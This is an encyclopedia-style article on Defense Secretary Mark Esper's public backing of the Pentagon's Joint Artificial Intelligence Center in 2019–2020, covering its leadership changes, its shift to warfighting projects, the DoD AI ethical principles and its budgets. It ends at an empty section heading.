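# Mark Esper's Support for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and Its Leadership, 2019–2020

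## The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and Esper's public case for it

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was a US Department of Defense office that worked to speed the adoption of artificial intelligence (AI) across the armed forces. The department set it up in June 2018 and merged it into a successor office in 2022. Mark Esper, who had been an infantry officer and Secretary of the Army, became Secretary of Defense on 23 July 2019 and served until President Donald Trump dismissed him on 9 November 2020. He called AI his first priority among military technologies and publicly praised the center more than once. Other people had founded the center and settled its mission and its place in the Pentagon before he became Secretary of Defense.

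### What the center was for

Patrick Shanahan, then the Deputy Secretary of Defense, ordered Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer (CIO), to create the JAIC, and the center became part of Deasy's office. Its first director was Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan. In March 2019 he told senators that the center had three tasks: to get AI tools to their users faster, to spread the benefits across the whole department, and to coordinate the department's many AI activities. His testimony is printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021). Congress had called for a joint approach to AI in a section of the fiscal 2019 defense authorization act, and the department borrowed from that section's wording when it described the center's role.

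The center concentrated on tools that service members could use soon and left long-range research to others. It ran some projects itself, called national mission initiatives. The first two were predictive maintenance, which began with forecasting repairs to the H-60 helicopter, and disaster relief, which covered wildfires and hurricanes. On other projects, a military service or another part of the department would lead and use the center's software, code libraries and advice.

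Predictive maintenance is an example of how the division of labor might work. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, had tried an airline supplier's forecasting software on the E-3 Sentry radar plane. Early results pointed to a possible 28 percent drop in unscheduled maintenance across six of the plane's sub-systems. The JAIC's role was to help apply the method to other aircraft and to ground vehicles.

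That last step depended on the services (the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and, from December 2019, the Space Force), which hold most of the military's money and staff. Apart from combat operations, the chain of command runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense, then to the civilian secretaries of the military departments, and then to the forces. The JAIC, as an office under the CIO, was outside that chain and did not command the services. Its director could offer them tools and try to persuade them, but an order binding on every service would normally have to come from the Secretary or his deputy, which is a large part of why a Secretary's backing mattered.

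The center was also small, with 30 people in March 2019, on loan from the services and other offices. It expected no permanent positions until fiscal 2020. Senator Joni Ernst, who chaired the hearing, spoke of hundreds of separate AI efforts that needed coordination. One was a $2 billion research campaign at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's long-range research arm.

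### July 2019: AI at number one

At his confirmation hearing on 16 July 2019, Esper told senators that he had just served 22 days as acting secretary of defense and had returned to his Army post because the law bars a nominee from serving as acting secretary while the nomination is pending (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Hearing to Conduct a Confirmation Hearing on the Expected Nomination*, 2019). When Senator Martin Heinrich asked about his main technology priorities, Esper replied, "Different people put different things at number one; for me, it's artificial intelligence" (Defense Daily, *Artificial Intelligence Top Technology Priority for SECDEF Nominee Esper*). *DoD Nominee Mark Esper Cites AI as Top Modernization Priority* (Edwards, 2019) reported that AI would lead his modernization work if the Senate confirmed him.

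As Army secretary, Esper had set up an AI task force at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It was an Army body, but it was tied to the JAIC from the start, because the October 2018 directive that created it, which Esper signed, named support for the center in its title. Katharina McFarland, who interviewed him at a conference that November, recalled that he had also mentioned the JAIC at the hearing, though she stumbled over its name.

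His written answers are more telling because they run to more than a hundred pages and cover nearly every part of the department. In *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Mark T. Esper*, the Senate Armed Services Committee listed AI among ten technologies that needed investment and asked what stood in the way of developing them. Esper cited the industrial base, the supply of graduates, duplicated work among the services, and the theft of intellectual property, especially in microelectronics. When the committee asked how the department found useful commercial technology, he pointed to the Defense Innovation Unit and a program on 5G networks. He did not mention the JAIC in either answer, or in his answer on setting realistic requirements for fast-moving fields such as AI.

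Esper made a much more definite commitment to another small office, the Close Combat Lethality Task Force, which his predecessor James Mattis had created in 2018 to make infantry squads more effective. He promised to "continue the direct and close relationship between the Secretary and this task force" and to see that it had the resources it needed. The comparison is a little unfair to him, since the committee asked about that task force by name and asked no such question about the JAIC. Even so, he made no similar promise to the center in either of his later speeches on AI.

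In another written answer, Esper said he expected his deputy to handle the department's internal management, including the program and budget questions that came with modernization, so much of the practical work of supporting AI would fall to the deputy. He also committed in writing to working with the under secretary for research and engineering to coordinate spending on key technologies, including AI, in the fiscal 2021 budget request. He would do this through the under secretary rather than the JAIC or the CIO.

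### November 2019: "we've got to empower the JAIC"

Esper made his fullest case on 5 November 2019, at a public conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a government advisory body that had first met that March. In *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that AI was a race and that whoever harnessed it first would have a decisive advantage on the battlefield "for many, many years."

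Esper based his argument on history. As a young officer in the Gulf War of 1991, he had watched American forces use laser-guided bombs, stealth aircraft and satellite navigation to defeat a Soviet-equipped Iraqi army within days. In July 2014, Russia surprised Ukrainian battalions near the border. Drones appeared overhead, cyberattacks struck the battalions' communications, and artillery destroyed most of their armored vehicles within minutes. China had declared that it would lead the world in AI by 2030, and hoped to skip the current generation of weapons and go straight to the next. Esper concluded that the United States had to get there first.

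These examples show that a new technology can decide a battle, but they give weaker support to the claim that being first brings a lasting lead. By Esper's own account, America's rivals took note of the Gulf War and spent the following years catching up. He likened AI to the space race, in which the Soviet Union launched the first satellite but the United States later overtook it (Esper asked his listeners to "set aside Sputnik"). China's hope of skipping a generation is also a latecomer's strategy. The 2014 attack, as he described it, involved no AI at all. The history supports a narrower point, that the advantage goes to the military that puts a technology to use quickly and on a large scale. This is a better argument for the JAIC, because its job was to help the military adopt AI rather than to invent it.

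Esper devoted only a few sentences of his prepared speech to the center. He said the department had set up the JAIC, and he described its role as integrating AI across the department's many levels. He gave predictive maintenance and cyber defense as examples, then added "more complex applications, like joint warfighting." General Shanahan had told senators eight months earlier that the center was sketching out a project on operations against major powers for fiscal 2020, so the move toward warfighting did not originate with Esper. Esper also complained that stopgap funding from Congress was slowing AI development.

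Afterwards, McFarland asked Esper how his leadership would get the department past its bureaucracy. He blamed the procurement system, which he called slow, and the risk-averse culture behind it. Changing that would take time, he said, starting with the laws and then moving to regulations and practices, and the services were moving at different rates. "But we've got to empower the JAIC", he said, so that it could overcome these obstacles and speed up the department's progress.

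It was a striking remark for a Secretary of Defense to make about a small office under the CIO, and Esper had identified a real problem. If companies already have useful software, taking years to buy it cancels much of the benefit. But he did not say what empowering the center would involve. It could have meant letting the center sign its own contracts, giving it control over some of the services' AI spending, or having its director report directly to him. He set no date and assigned nobody to work it out. As head of the department, he was in a position to start what he said "we've got to" do. The question of whether anyone followed up belongs with the later dispute over the center's authority.

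Esper was somewhat more concrete about staff. When McFarland asked for examples of good collaboration between government, universities and industry, Esper ended by saying he would probably put people first, ahead of the systems they need. The department could not match private salaries, so it was trying to use powers Congress had already granted to recruit people in mid-career and vary their pay. In his written answers in July, he had gone further and backed a separate personnel system for highly technical civilians, with direct hiring and pay closer to the market. He was talking about the whole department, but the JAIC stood to gain because General Shanahan had named talent as one of its three main concerns.

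McFarland also asked how AI would change war, and Esper gave the example of a tank crew. Today, he said, crew members scan the battlefield and call out enemy targets, with some help from sensors. He asked the audience to imagine AI connected to all those sensors and scanning the horizon constantly. Within milliseconds, it would distinguish a civilian truck from an enemy vehicle and a tank from a lighter fighting vehicle. It would also identify which vehicle had its turret pointed at the crew and which was the most immediate threat, and it could turn the gun toward that threat. A person, the "man in the loop," would then decide whether to fire.

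Esper offered this as an example of what AI might do, not as a JAIC project. In his example, the machine does the finding, sorting, ranking and aiming, and a person makes the final decision. The value of that decision depends on how accurate the sorting is, because the crew sees a threat that the software has already labeled and gains its extra seconds by not labeling it themselves. DARPA's deputy director, Peter Highnam, had shown the Senate Armed Services Committee in March how fragile such sorting could be. A little added noise, which a person would hardly notice, led an image classifier to label a panda a gibbon, and a small sticker led to a stop sign being classified as a speed limit sign. Highnam warned that this took camouflage and deception to "a whole new level." An enemy would have good reason to make a tank look like a truck. Esper promised lawful and ethical use of AI and welcomed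 a set of ethical principles that the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, had just proposed, but he did not address the chance that the software might misidentify a vehicle.

### September 2020: a list of projects

Esper next spoke about the center at length on 9 September 2020, at the center's own symposium. By then it had changed directors and made joint warfighting its main effort. *Secretary of Defense Remarks for DOD Artificial Intelligence Symposium and Exposition* opens with Esper thanking Nand Mulchandani, who was then leading the center, and his team. Esper said that more than 200 people now worked there, nearly seven times the number in March 2019.

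Esper repeated his argument from the year before, including the example of the smart bombs of 1991, and then went through a long list of projects. The JAIC ran many of them but not all, so it is easy to give the center too much credit.

| What Esper cited | Who ran it | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Champions, a nine-week course for staff who develop and deliver AI | JAIC | Launched, with plans to extend it to the whole department over the next year |
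| Six-week course for more than 80 purchasing staff | JAIC, with the Defense Acquisition University and the Naval Postgraduate School | Pilot due in October |
| AI Partnership for Defense, with more than 10 nations | JAIC | Launch due the following week |
| Shared cloud platform for testing and fielding AI | JAIC | Under construction |
| Computer vision for wildfires and floods | JAIC | Under way |
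| Forecasting tool for pandemic supplies and hotspots | JAIC, with industry | Had helped US Northern Command |
| Simulated F-16 dogfights | DARPA | Complete, with a contest between real aircraft planned for 2024 |
| Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, on sharing radio frequencies | DARPA | Cited as a demonstration |
| Prototypes built with universities | Army AI Task Force and Air Force AI Accelerator | Under way |

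Esper's most dramatic example came from DARPA. An AI system had soundly beaten an experienced Air Force pilot in the last of three simulated combats, and Esper used the result to show what machine learning could mean for war. He gave no comparable example from the JAIC. On combat, he said only that the center was helping the joint force "organize, fight, and win at machine speed." The work he described in any detail was training, shared infrastructure, diplomacy or emergency relief. Secrecy or the setting may partly explain this. General Shanahan's team had started the disaster work in the center's first months.

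The cloud platform was probably the item closest to the center's founding purpose. Many parts of the department lacked the computing tools to build and check AI themselves. A shared platform would let them test and field it faster, and Esper expected it to reduce duplicate projects. If the services chose to use it, the platform would also let the JAIC influence them without commanding them. The partnership with other militaries would focus first on putting ethical principles into the way AI is built and delivered, following those the department had adopted in February 2020, and later on sharing data and making allied systems work together.

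This was by far the most specific of his three statements, with dates, course lengths and numbers of trainees that could be checked later. Most of them, though, were plans the center had already made and Esper was announcing on its behalf. He mentioned new money in only one sentence, saying that the department planned, with the support of Congress, to ask for additional funds for the services, not the JAIC, to expand training. He also said the department was committed to reforming outdated policies and modernizing the way it buys things, the problem he had raised with McFarland ten months before. This time he did not call for the center to have more power to deal with it.

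## The 2020 change of director and the turn to joint warfighting

The JAIC had three leaders in 2020. General Shanahan left on 1 June, Nand Mulchandani ran the center as acting director over the summer, and Lieutenant General Michael Groen of the Marine Corps took over on 1 October. In the same year the center, which had started with work on helicopter repairs and wildfires, made combat its main effort. This shift began under Shanahan. Before he left, he had announced it, and the center had reorganized and hired a contractor for the combat work.

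### Three directors in one year

General Shanahan came to the center from Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to use software to analyze drone video. *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles* (Klare, 2020) describes the project's aim as identifying possible military targets in masses of footage. Google worked on Maven but let its contract lapse after its employees protested in 2018. According to Inside Defense, General Shanahan had to respond to fears, raised by Google's withdrawal, that American technology companies would refuse to work with the Pentagon on AI.

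At the end of January 2020, C4ISRNET's *Pentagon’s top artificial intelligence official to retire* first reported General Shanahan's planned retirement, and the center's spokesman said the search for a successor had already begun. Mulchandani, the center's chief technology officer, became interim director on 1 June. He had joined the center in June 2019 after about 25 years in the software industry, most recently as a vice president at Citrix. In C4ISRNET's *Interim director takes over Joint Artificial Intelligence Center*, Shanahan said the foundations were in place and the center now had one to two years to show it was making a difference.

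Esper had no visible part in appointing General Shanahan or Mulchandani. Shanahan got the job in December 2018, when Esper was still Secretary of the Army. Defense Daily reported that the center itself named Mulchandani, and press accounts of the handover do not mention Esper.

Mulchandani could not keep the post because he was a civilian and the center reserved it for a three-star officer. Security Magazine's *Nand Mulchandani Assumes Role as Acting Director* gives the requirement as a "three-star general or flag officer", which would also allow a vice admiral. FedScoop's *A new JAIC director is on the way* attributes the rule to the center, but neither article gives a reason for it. Rank probably mattered because the JAIC could not give the services orders. A lieutenant general can at least deal with many of their senior officers as an equal, and has spent a career learning how they work.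 But the rule also delayed the appointment, because an officer needs the President's nomination and the Senate's consent to take a three-star post. The center therefore spent four months under a temporary head during its biggest change.

The search ended on 10 September, the day after Esper thanked Mulchandani at the center's symposium, when the Pentagon announced that Trump had nominated Groen. Groen, then a major general, would receive a third star with the job. He had served in the Marine Corps for nearly 35 years and, like General Shanahan, came from military intelligence. He had been director of intelligence for the Joint Chiefs of Staff and was now deputy chief of computer network operations at the National Security Agency.

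MeriTalk, citing an announcement from Esper, reported that the White House had nominated Groen. The announcement is weak evidence that Esper chose him, because it uses a stock sentence in which the Secretary announces that "the president has made the following nomination." In *General Officer Announcements 2020* (2020), an unofficial collection of these releases, the same sentence introduces dozens of other officers, and after Esper's dismissal it appears under the name of the acting secretary, Christopher Miller. One version of the release identifies the nominee as "Patrick M. Shanahan", the name of the former deputy secretary, but lists Groen's job at the National Security Agency. Nominations at this rank normally pass through the Secretary's office, so Esper presumably approved this one, but the announcement does not show that he sought Groen out or preferred him to another candidate.

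Groen became director on 1 October, according to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's *Lieutenant General Michael S. Groen*. *Senate Confirms LtGen Michael Groen as JAIC Director* (Sybert, 2020) reported his confirmation the following week. Esper left office less than six weeks after Groen started.

### Combat work before the handover

The center had started with maintenance and disaster relief because they were less risky and easier for the public to accept. According to a press report that SDQuebec reposted, General Shanahan told an intelligence conference in 2019 that combat-related work, including intelligence analysis and targeting, would follow the next year. He ruled out giving AI control of a nuclear launch. Booz Allen Hamilton (2020) also says the center announced the move in 2019. Esper's mention of "joint warfighting" that November followed the center's plans.

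The center reorganized in March 2020, a change its staff called "JAIC 2.0 – Realignment" in briefing slides from that May, *Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The slides list joint warfighting operations among the center's mission initiatives. Disaster relief no longer appears under its own name, and predictive maintenance has become part of joint logistics. According to the slides, staff would now look for needs that several customers shared and build platforms for all of them, where before they might have built a separate application for each. Near the front, the slides quote Esper's 2019 line about the decisive advantage of harnessing AI first. The staff were using his words to explain why their work mattered, but the slides do not attribute any part of the reorganization to him.

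The contract with Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, came next, though press accounts differ on whether it was awarded before or after the handover. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Gains ‘Overwhelming Support’ From Tech Firms* (2020) dates the award to June, which would put it under Mulchandani, while C4ISRNET dates it to May.

The May date is correct. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other federal agencies, handled the award. GSA (2020) announced it jointly with the JAIC on 18 May, in a release that quotes General Shanahan as director. The contract record in HigherGov's *47QTCK18D0004-47QFCA20F0032* lists 8 May as the start of the period of performance. The June date probably comes from Booz Allen's 10 June press release.

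Under the contract, Booz Allen would lead the technical work for the warfighting initiative and bring in other companies. The tasks included labeling and cleaning data, building AI products, and fitting those products into existing military systems. The contract ceiling was $800 million over five years, more than the center expected to spend.

General Shanahan was open about the change in his last weeks as director. Defense Daily's *JAIC Director Places Battlefield AI As Top Priority* reports that he made warfighting the center's first priority for the coming year and said the Booz Allen work would include smart sensors and "cognitive assistance" tools, software that helps people deal with information. On his last day in charge, according to FedScoop's *Military’s AI hub is ready to think about war*, he said the center was ready to bring AI to the battlefield. He described plans for command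 networks, coordinated weapons fire, jamming and other electronic warfare, military transport, and using AI to bring more firepower to bear than an enemy could.

### Mulchandani's briefing of 8 July 2020

Mulchandani explained the new direction at his first Pentagon press conference. He named six mission initiatives, which MeriTalk lists as joint warfighting operations, warfighter health, business process transformation, threat reduction and protection, joint logistics, and joint information warfare. Joint information warfare was the newest and included cyber operations. He said the center was spending more on joint warfighting in fiscal 2020 than on all the other initiatives combined.

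Warfighting took more than half of the center's spending on mission initiatives, though not necessarily more than half of its whole budget, which also covered staff and shared computing. This spending is a stronger sign of the center's priorities than the speeches, because money spent on warfighting could not go to other projects. The older projects continued. In September, Deasy, the CIO, said that Army special operations maintainers were using the center's software to monitor the engines of their Black Hawk helicopters (Vergun, 2020, *Delivering AI to Warfighters Is Strategic Imperative*).

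Mulchandani tied the shift to the National Defense Strategy and its goal of staying ahead of America's strategic competitors. C4ISRNET saw a more immediate cause in Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the services in one network. An Army battery could then fire at a target that a Navy aircraft had found, without staff passing the details by hand between the services' systems. The Air Force was leading the JADC2 effort. Mulchandani said that JADC2 was a collection of platforms, not a single product, and that the JAIC was building "the AI component on top."

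Linking every sensor and unit gives a commander far more information than any staff can read, a problem AI might help with. According to Nextgov's *JADC2 tops Pentagon's artificial intelligence efforts*, the center was investing in tools to pick out items of interest, make predictions and clear up this overload. But the JAIC's JADC2 software would have less to work with if a service was slow to connect its systems or share its data.

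### How the fire-support assistant would work

Mulchandani gave the most detail about one project, the Fire Support Cognitive Assistant, which the JAIC was developing with the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab and the Army office that buys tactical communications equipment. Fire support is the artillery or air power that troops call on to hit a target.

Requests reached a command post among many other messages. Mulchandani said that a person looking over the shoulder of someone handling targets would see "10 to 15 different chat windows all moving at the same time." Computers carried the messages, but the person at the screen still had to read every window, recognize which messages mattered, connect those about the same event, and decide what to deal with first.

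The assistant would take over part of the reading. It relied on natural language processing, software that extracts meaning from ordinary writing. It would condense incoming messages and put loose text into a more regular form, presumably by picking out details such as the sender, the place and the request. It would then highlight the messages it rated most important, and a member of staff would look at the result and decide what to do. As Mulchandani put it, "there's still a human sitting in front of a screen who's actually being assisted."

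Mulchandani started with language for practical reasons. Maven depended on recognizing objects in video, a technology he said was not ready for large-scale use. Breaking Defense adds that online advertisers had spent heavily on language software, which led to rapid progress. He also thought military procedures suited automation because the services had already written them down in detail and trained people to follow them the same way every time.

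The design leaves the decision with a person, but that person relies on the software's version of events. Suppose two units request artillery at once, and one of them, under heavy attack, types its request in hurried abbreviations that the software handles badly. If that request drops down the list, the officer may never make a decision about it. An error in a summary, such as a wrong map reference, could be worse. The officer could check the original messages, but the assistant is meant to spare people that reading, and they would have the least time for it when message traffic was heaviest. The tank crew Esper imagined was in much the same position, because its targets were already labeled.

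In its account of General Shanahan's last day, FedScoop noted that most AI remained vulnerable to junk data deliberately supplied by an adversary. An opponent who got into the network might send false messages to bury real ones. A useful test of the assistant would therefore measure the time it saved and count the urgent messages it missed or misread, both in normal conditions and under attack.

### The argument over "lethal" AI

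At the July briefing, a reporter asked about General Shanahan's reported remark, shortly before he retired, that the military was about to field-test its first "lethal" AI. Mulchandani replied that many of the center's products would go into weapons systems, but "none of them right now are going to be autonomous weapons systems." He confirmed that a warfighting project was about to enter testing and said it was probably the center's flagship. He described it only as "tactical edge AI", meaning AI for units close to the fighting, and said human operators would keep full control.

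This did not contradict General Shanahan. A weapon is autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further human action, but software that only helps an officer choose where to aim can also help kill people. Mulchandani was asked about lethality and gave an assurance about autonomy. He seems to have known the difference, since Nextgov quotes him as not wanting to stray into "autonomy and lethality versus lethality itself." In VentureBeat's *The Pentagon’s AI director talks killer robots, facial recognition, and China*, he called the killer robot an extreme case that the center's technology was nowhere near.

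Deasy, like General Shanahan, had used such language. When the warfighting initiative was still a plan for the following year, he called it the center's "first lethality project", and the center's spokesman said it might involve targeting, according to Executive Gov. Part of the confusion comes from Pentagon jargon, in which "lethal" can describe almost anything that makes a force fight better. By that standard, the fire-support assistant was lethal even though it only sorted messages. C4ISRNET treats the flagship project as separate from the assistant, and Mulchandani did not name it, so outsiders could not tell how close it came to being a weapon.

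Critics of military AI had reason to care about more than full autonomy. Breaking Defense acknowledged that tools like the assistant can help commanders pick targets for deadly strikes, which was part of what had upset Google's employees about Maven. General Shanahan said that some in NATO suspected American AI work was too focused on lethal weapons, and that members preferred to start with uses such as maintenance and disaster relief.

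The center's answer relied on both human control and testing. It had a testing team, and General Shanahan wanted it to become the "gold standard" for checking AI, ahead of Silicon Valley. A Pentagon rule, Directive 3000.09, required an elaborate review of automated systems that might kill people, but did not ban autonomous weapons outright. Testing bears most directly on the assistant's weak point, because human control offers limited protection if the human cannot see the software's mistakes, and good tests could show how often it makes them. Mulchandani said the center now had contracts with all the major technology companies, including Google. That suggests the industry's resistance had softened, but it does not show whether the critics were right about targeting.

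### The ethical principles and the contractors

The center also pointed to a set of ethical principles that the Defense Innovation Board had recommended to Esper in October 2019 after 15 months of consultation. Military Times' *The Pentagon promises to use artificial intelligence for good, not evil* (2020) reported that Esper approved them in a memo released on 24 February 2020. Deasy said that Esper had directed him to adopt them, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*. The JAIC got the job of coordinating how the department put them into practice.

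The text is in U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, and it covers combat and non-combat uses alike:

- **Responsible:** staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology, and others can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
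- **Reliable:** each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** the department designs systems so that it can detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves.

The reliability principle would require the center to state exactly what kind of message traffic the fire-support assistant was for and to test it on that traffic. Under the last principle, a command post would need a way to turn the assistant off and go back to its chat windows. But the principles set no acceptable error rate and do not specify how much time a person needs to check the software's work. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) objected that "appropriate levels of judgment and care" could mean many things. That is a fair criticism of the principles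 alone, but their effect would depend on the tests, contracts and rules that officials built on them.

That mattered even more for contractors, because the principles place duties on the department and its personnel and do not mention companies. A firm such as Booz Allen would take on a duty only if its contract contained one. In late May Mulchandani said that the JAIC had experimented with putting the ethics policies into its request for proposals, the document in which the government tells bidders what it wants. MeriTalk described the Booz Allen award as one of the department's first attempts to do so. Mulchandani also spoke of a "huge internal debate" over how to turn the principles into working code.

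By July the center was writing the principles into its contracts, including the one with Booz Allen, but Breaking Defense noted that they were not yet legally binding. In its announcement, Booz Allen made only a loose commitment, describing the work as "guided by" the principles. A contract could still impose enforceable duties, such as passing a particular test before payment or keeping records of the training data. None of the public accounts describes a term of that kind or a penalty for breaking one. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the principles in a 2021 memo that also called for managing AI risks throughout the purchasing process, and she again put the JAIC in charge of coordinating the work.

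## How much money the center had

The JAIC's budget nearly tripled in fiscal 2020 and then grew more slowly. It was $89 million in fiscal 2019, $242.5 million in 2020 and $278.2 million in 2021, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The whole defense budget was more than $700 billion a year.

### Requests, appropriations and spending

| Fiscal year | Research request (budget documents) | Total request (press reports only) | Total budget (GAO) |
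|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | None under this budget line | No figure | $89 million |
| 2020 | $208.834 million | $268 million | $242.5 million |
| 2021 | $132.058 million | $290 million | $278.2 million |

No research request is listed for 2019 because the center ran that year on money from the CIO's budget. The department then moved the center's funding to the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's computing, although the center's director still reported to Deasy. FedScoop put the center's initial funding at $93 million, slightly higher than GAO's figure.

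The center's funding is best documented for fiscal 2020. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), published that March, lists a request for $208.834 million in research money. Congress cut $25 million as a general reduction, leaving $183.834 million, according to the agency's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2021 Budget Estimates* (2020). The total request of $268 million comes only from FedScoop, but subtracting the $25 million cut gives $243 million, very close to GAO's figure. The roughly $59 million not requested for research presumably paid for operations, including staff.

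For fiscal 2021 the department asked for $51.8 million less in research money than Congress had just provided. But General Shanahan, quoted by Inside Defense, said the center's total request was $290 million, up from $242 million. If his totals are right, money for everything except research rose from about $59 million to about $158 million. The agency attributed the drop in research money to the transfer of work on disaster relief, predictive maintenance and cyber defense, and it planned to start handing the first two to the services and other partners in fiscal 2021. The center was supposed to get a tool running and then pass it on. GAO's figure for the year is about $12 million below the request Shanahan described.

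All of these figures are budgeted amounts and don't show what the center spent. A budget lets an office commit money to contracts and salaries, but the cash may go out much later. In February 2020, more than four months into the fiscal year, the agency still listed the full $183.834 million under a single heading, with the contractors "TBD" and an award date of March. When Mulchandani discussed joint warfighting that July, he compared spending across the initiatives but gave no dollar amount.

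### The $34 million projection

The fiscal 2020 request included $208.834 million for the center in the first year, but projected $34.134 million a year for research from 2021 to 2024, a drop of 84 percent. At the time, this could have suggested that the center was about to shrink.

Projections like this are part of the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, which the department rewrites every year. Congress was voting on the fiscal 2020 money, and the figures for later years did not bind it or the next Secretary of Defense. They still matter inside the Pentagon because the next budget starts from them. An office with $34 million in the plan has to persuade someone to find the rest of the money it needs, often at another program's expense. It also can't easily promise a military service that it will still be supporting a piece of software in three years.

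The same figure four years in a row looks like a placeholder. The Department of Defense's *Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Team (AWCFT)* shows almost the same pattern for Project Maven, which had its own budget, with a request of $221.235 million for fiscal 2020 and then about $45 million a year. The department seems to have funded its main AI projects heavily for one year and put off decisions about later years, so the drop was probably not a judgment on the JAIC.

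In February 2020 the department asked for $132.058 million in research money for the JAIC in fiscal 2021. That was $97.924 million more than it had planned a year earlier, or nearly four times the old plan, but more than a quarter less than the previous year's money. The agency said the increase over the earlier plan would speed up delivery of AI for the military departments to adopt. Planned research money for 2021 to 2024 rose from about $137 million to $541 million, and the new plan reached $154.755 million in 2025. Maven's figure for 2021 also jumped, to $250.107 million, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2020).

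In December 2019, between the two requests, the RAND Corporation published *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, a study that the JAIC had commissioned. Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019) wrote that they had no basis for judging whether the center had enough money, but they were concerned about how long the money would last. People they interviewed in industry had told them that changing a large organization takes a sizable and generally rising commitment over several years. The February plan, though still only a plan, came much closer to that advice.

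### Which budgets Esper shaped

The department published the fiscal 2020 request in March 2019, when Esper was still Secretary of the Army. He was Secretary of Defense by the time Congress cut it.

The fiscal 2021 budget request was Esper's. On 5 November 2019 he said the department was "in the final weeks" of building its next budget, and the request went to Congress the following February. He also looked closely at some fairly small items. The Joint Staff's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2020) attributes an $8 million cut in an air and missile defense program to "the Secretary of Defense's Defense-Wide Review". The JAIC's research money was in the same defense-wide part of the budget, and it was higher than in the earlier plan.

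This is the best budget evidence of Esper's support, but the agency's explanation of the JAIC's increase does not mention him or his review. He had left program and budget questions largely to his deputy, and Maven's funding also rose, which suggests a wider decision about AI. Esper approved a budget that quadrupled the center's planned research money, but it is unknown whether he asked for the increase or merely accepted it.

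Esper defended AI funding in public. According to FedScoop, he told the House Armed Services Committee that more research money for AI, 5G, hypersonic weapons and the data links for JADC2 would let the United States keep up with changes in warfare. The budget request included $841 million for AI across the department, part of it for the JAIC.

### The continuing resolution

When Esper spoke in November 2019, fiscal 2020 was a month old and the government was running on a continuing resolution. He said the resolution was harming readiness and limiting the department's ability to develop AI at the speed and scale it needed. He warned Congress that short-term budget uncertainty had long-term strategic consequences.

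The JAIC was more exposed to a continuing resolution than most offices because its budget was about to grow so much. At the fiscal 2019 rate, it would have had about $7 million a month, compared with about $20 million under the full-year budget. It also planned to begin its joint warfighting and warfighter health initiatives in fiscal 2020. A continuing resolution generally bars new programs, though a new initiative inside an existing office may not count as one.

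Esper's complaint was general, and he did not name a JAIC project that had stalled. The budget documents contain little evidence to support it. In March 2019, before the stopgap began, the Defense Information Systems Agency expected to award the center's research contracts in March 2020, the main date in its published schedule. Its next budget, with tables dated 21 January 2020, showed a full-year sum enacted by Congress and the same award date, though the stopgap may well have slowed hiring and preparation.

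### Why the $800 million contract was not a budget

The "5-year, $800 million task order" that GSA announced for Booz Allen set a ceiling on spending. The government commits money to such an order in stages as it asks for work, and the total can fall well short of the limit. Dividing the ceiling evenly over five years gives $160 million a year, which can greatly overstate how much money the center had. A high ceiling mainly saves officials from having to arrange a new contract if the work grows.

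In July 2020, Mulchandani acknowledged that the Booz Allen order was larger than the JAIC's budget for the next few years and that the center would not spend all of it, according to C4ISRNET. The February projections put the center's research funding at about $696 million for fiscal 2021 to 2025, which was less than the order's ceiling.

Aviation Today's *Pentagon and Military Service Budget Requests for AI May See Avionics Application* (2020) reported an unrelated $800 million figure, a request for AI research in fiscal 2021 alone. The request covered the JAIC, Maven and other work, and the figure was probably the $841 million rounded down.

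### Why nobody could total the military's AI spending

The JAIC's budget is fairly easy to find because the center had its own budget line, unlike most military AI. If the Army buys a vehicle with image-recognition software, for example, the budget lists only the vehicle. Tarraf and colleagues found that the department's budgets did not account for AI when it was a small part of a larger platform, and that officials had not agreed on what counted as an AI investment. Their analysis of the spending is in an annex that RAND did not release.

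In March 2019, General Shanahan was trying to get a count of AI projects. In the Senate hearing record that contains *Prepared Statement by Michael Brown*, he said that about 511 projects in fiscal 2018 had AI as their main focus. He wanted to establish the purpose and cost of the projects planned for fiscal 2020, and said that this was not meant "to threaten somebody's budget." Civilian agencies were in a similar position. The *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* from NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, uses the fiscal 2020 request as the baseline for tracking AI research money across the government.

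Three years later, the count of AI activities was still incomplete. GAO reported that the JAIC had given Congress a first inventory in April 2021, but that the inventory left out classified work. A JAIC official also told GAO that the $841 million request did not include all of the department's AI investment, so the figure is better read as a minimum.

One published figure for the Pentagon's AI-specific activity is far too low. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Efforts Disorganized* (2019) reported that the only such figure in RAND's public text was $15 million, or 0.002 percent of the defense budget. The article noted that this excluded AI inside larger programs, but that doesn't explain the gap. The JAIC was not a small part of a larger platform, and it alone had requested almost 14 times as much in research money that year.

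The likely explanation is a misreading. Tarraf and colleagues give $15 million as the annual cost above which an AI project had to be coordinated with the JAIC. Patrick Shanahan set that threshold in the memo that created the center. Such a rule would make no sense if the whole department spent only $15 million a year on AI. The threshold applies to a single project, so it does not conflict with the figure for the office's annual request.

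### The JEDI delay

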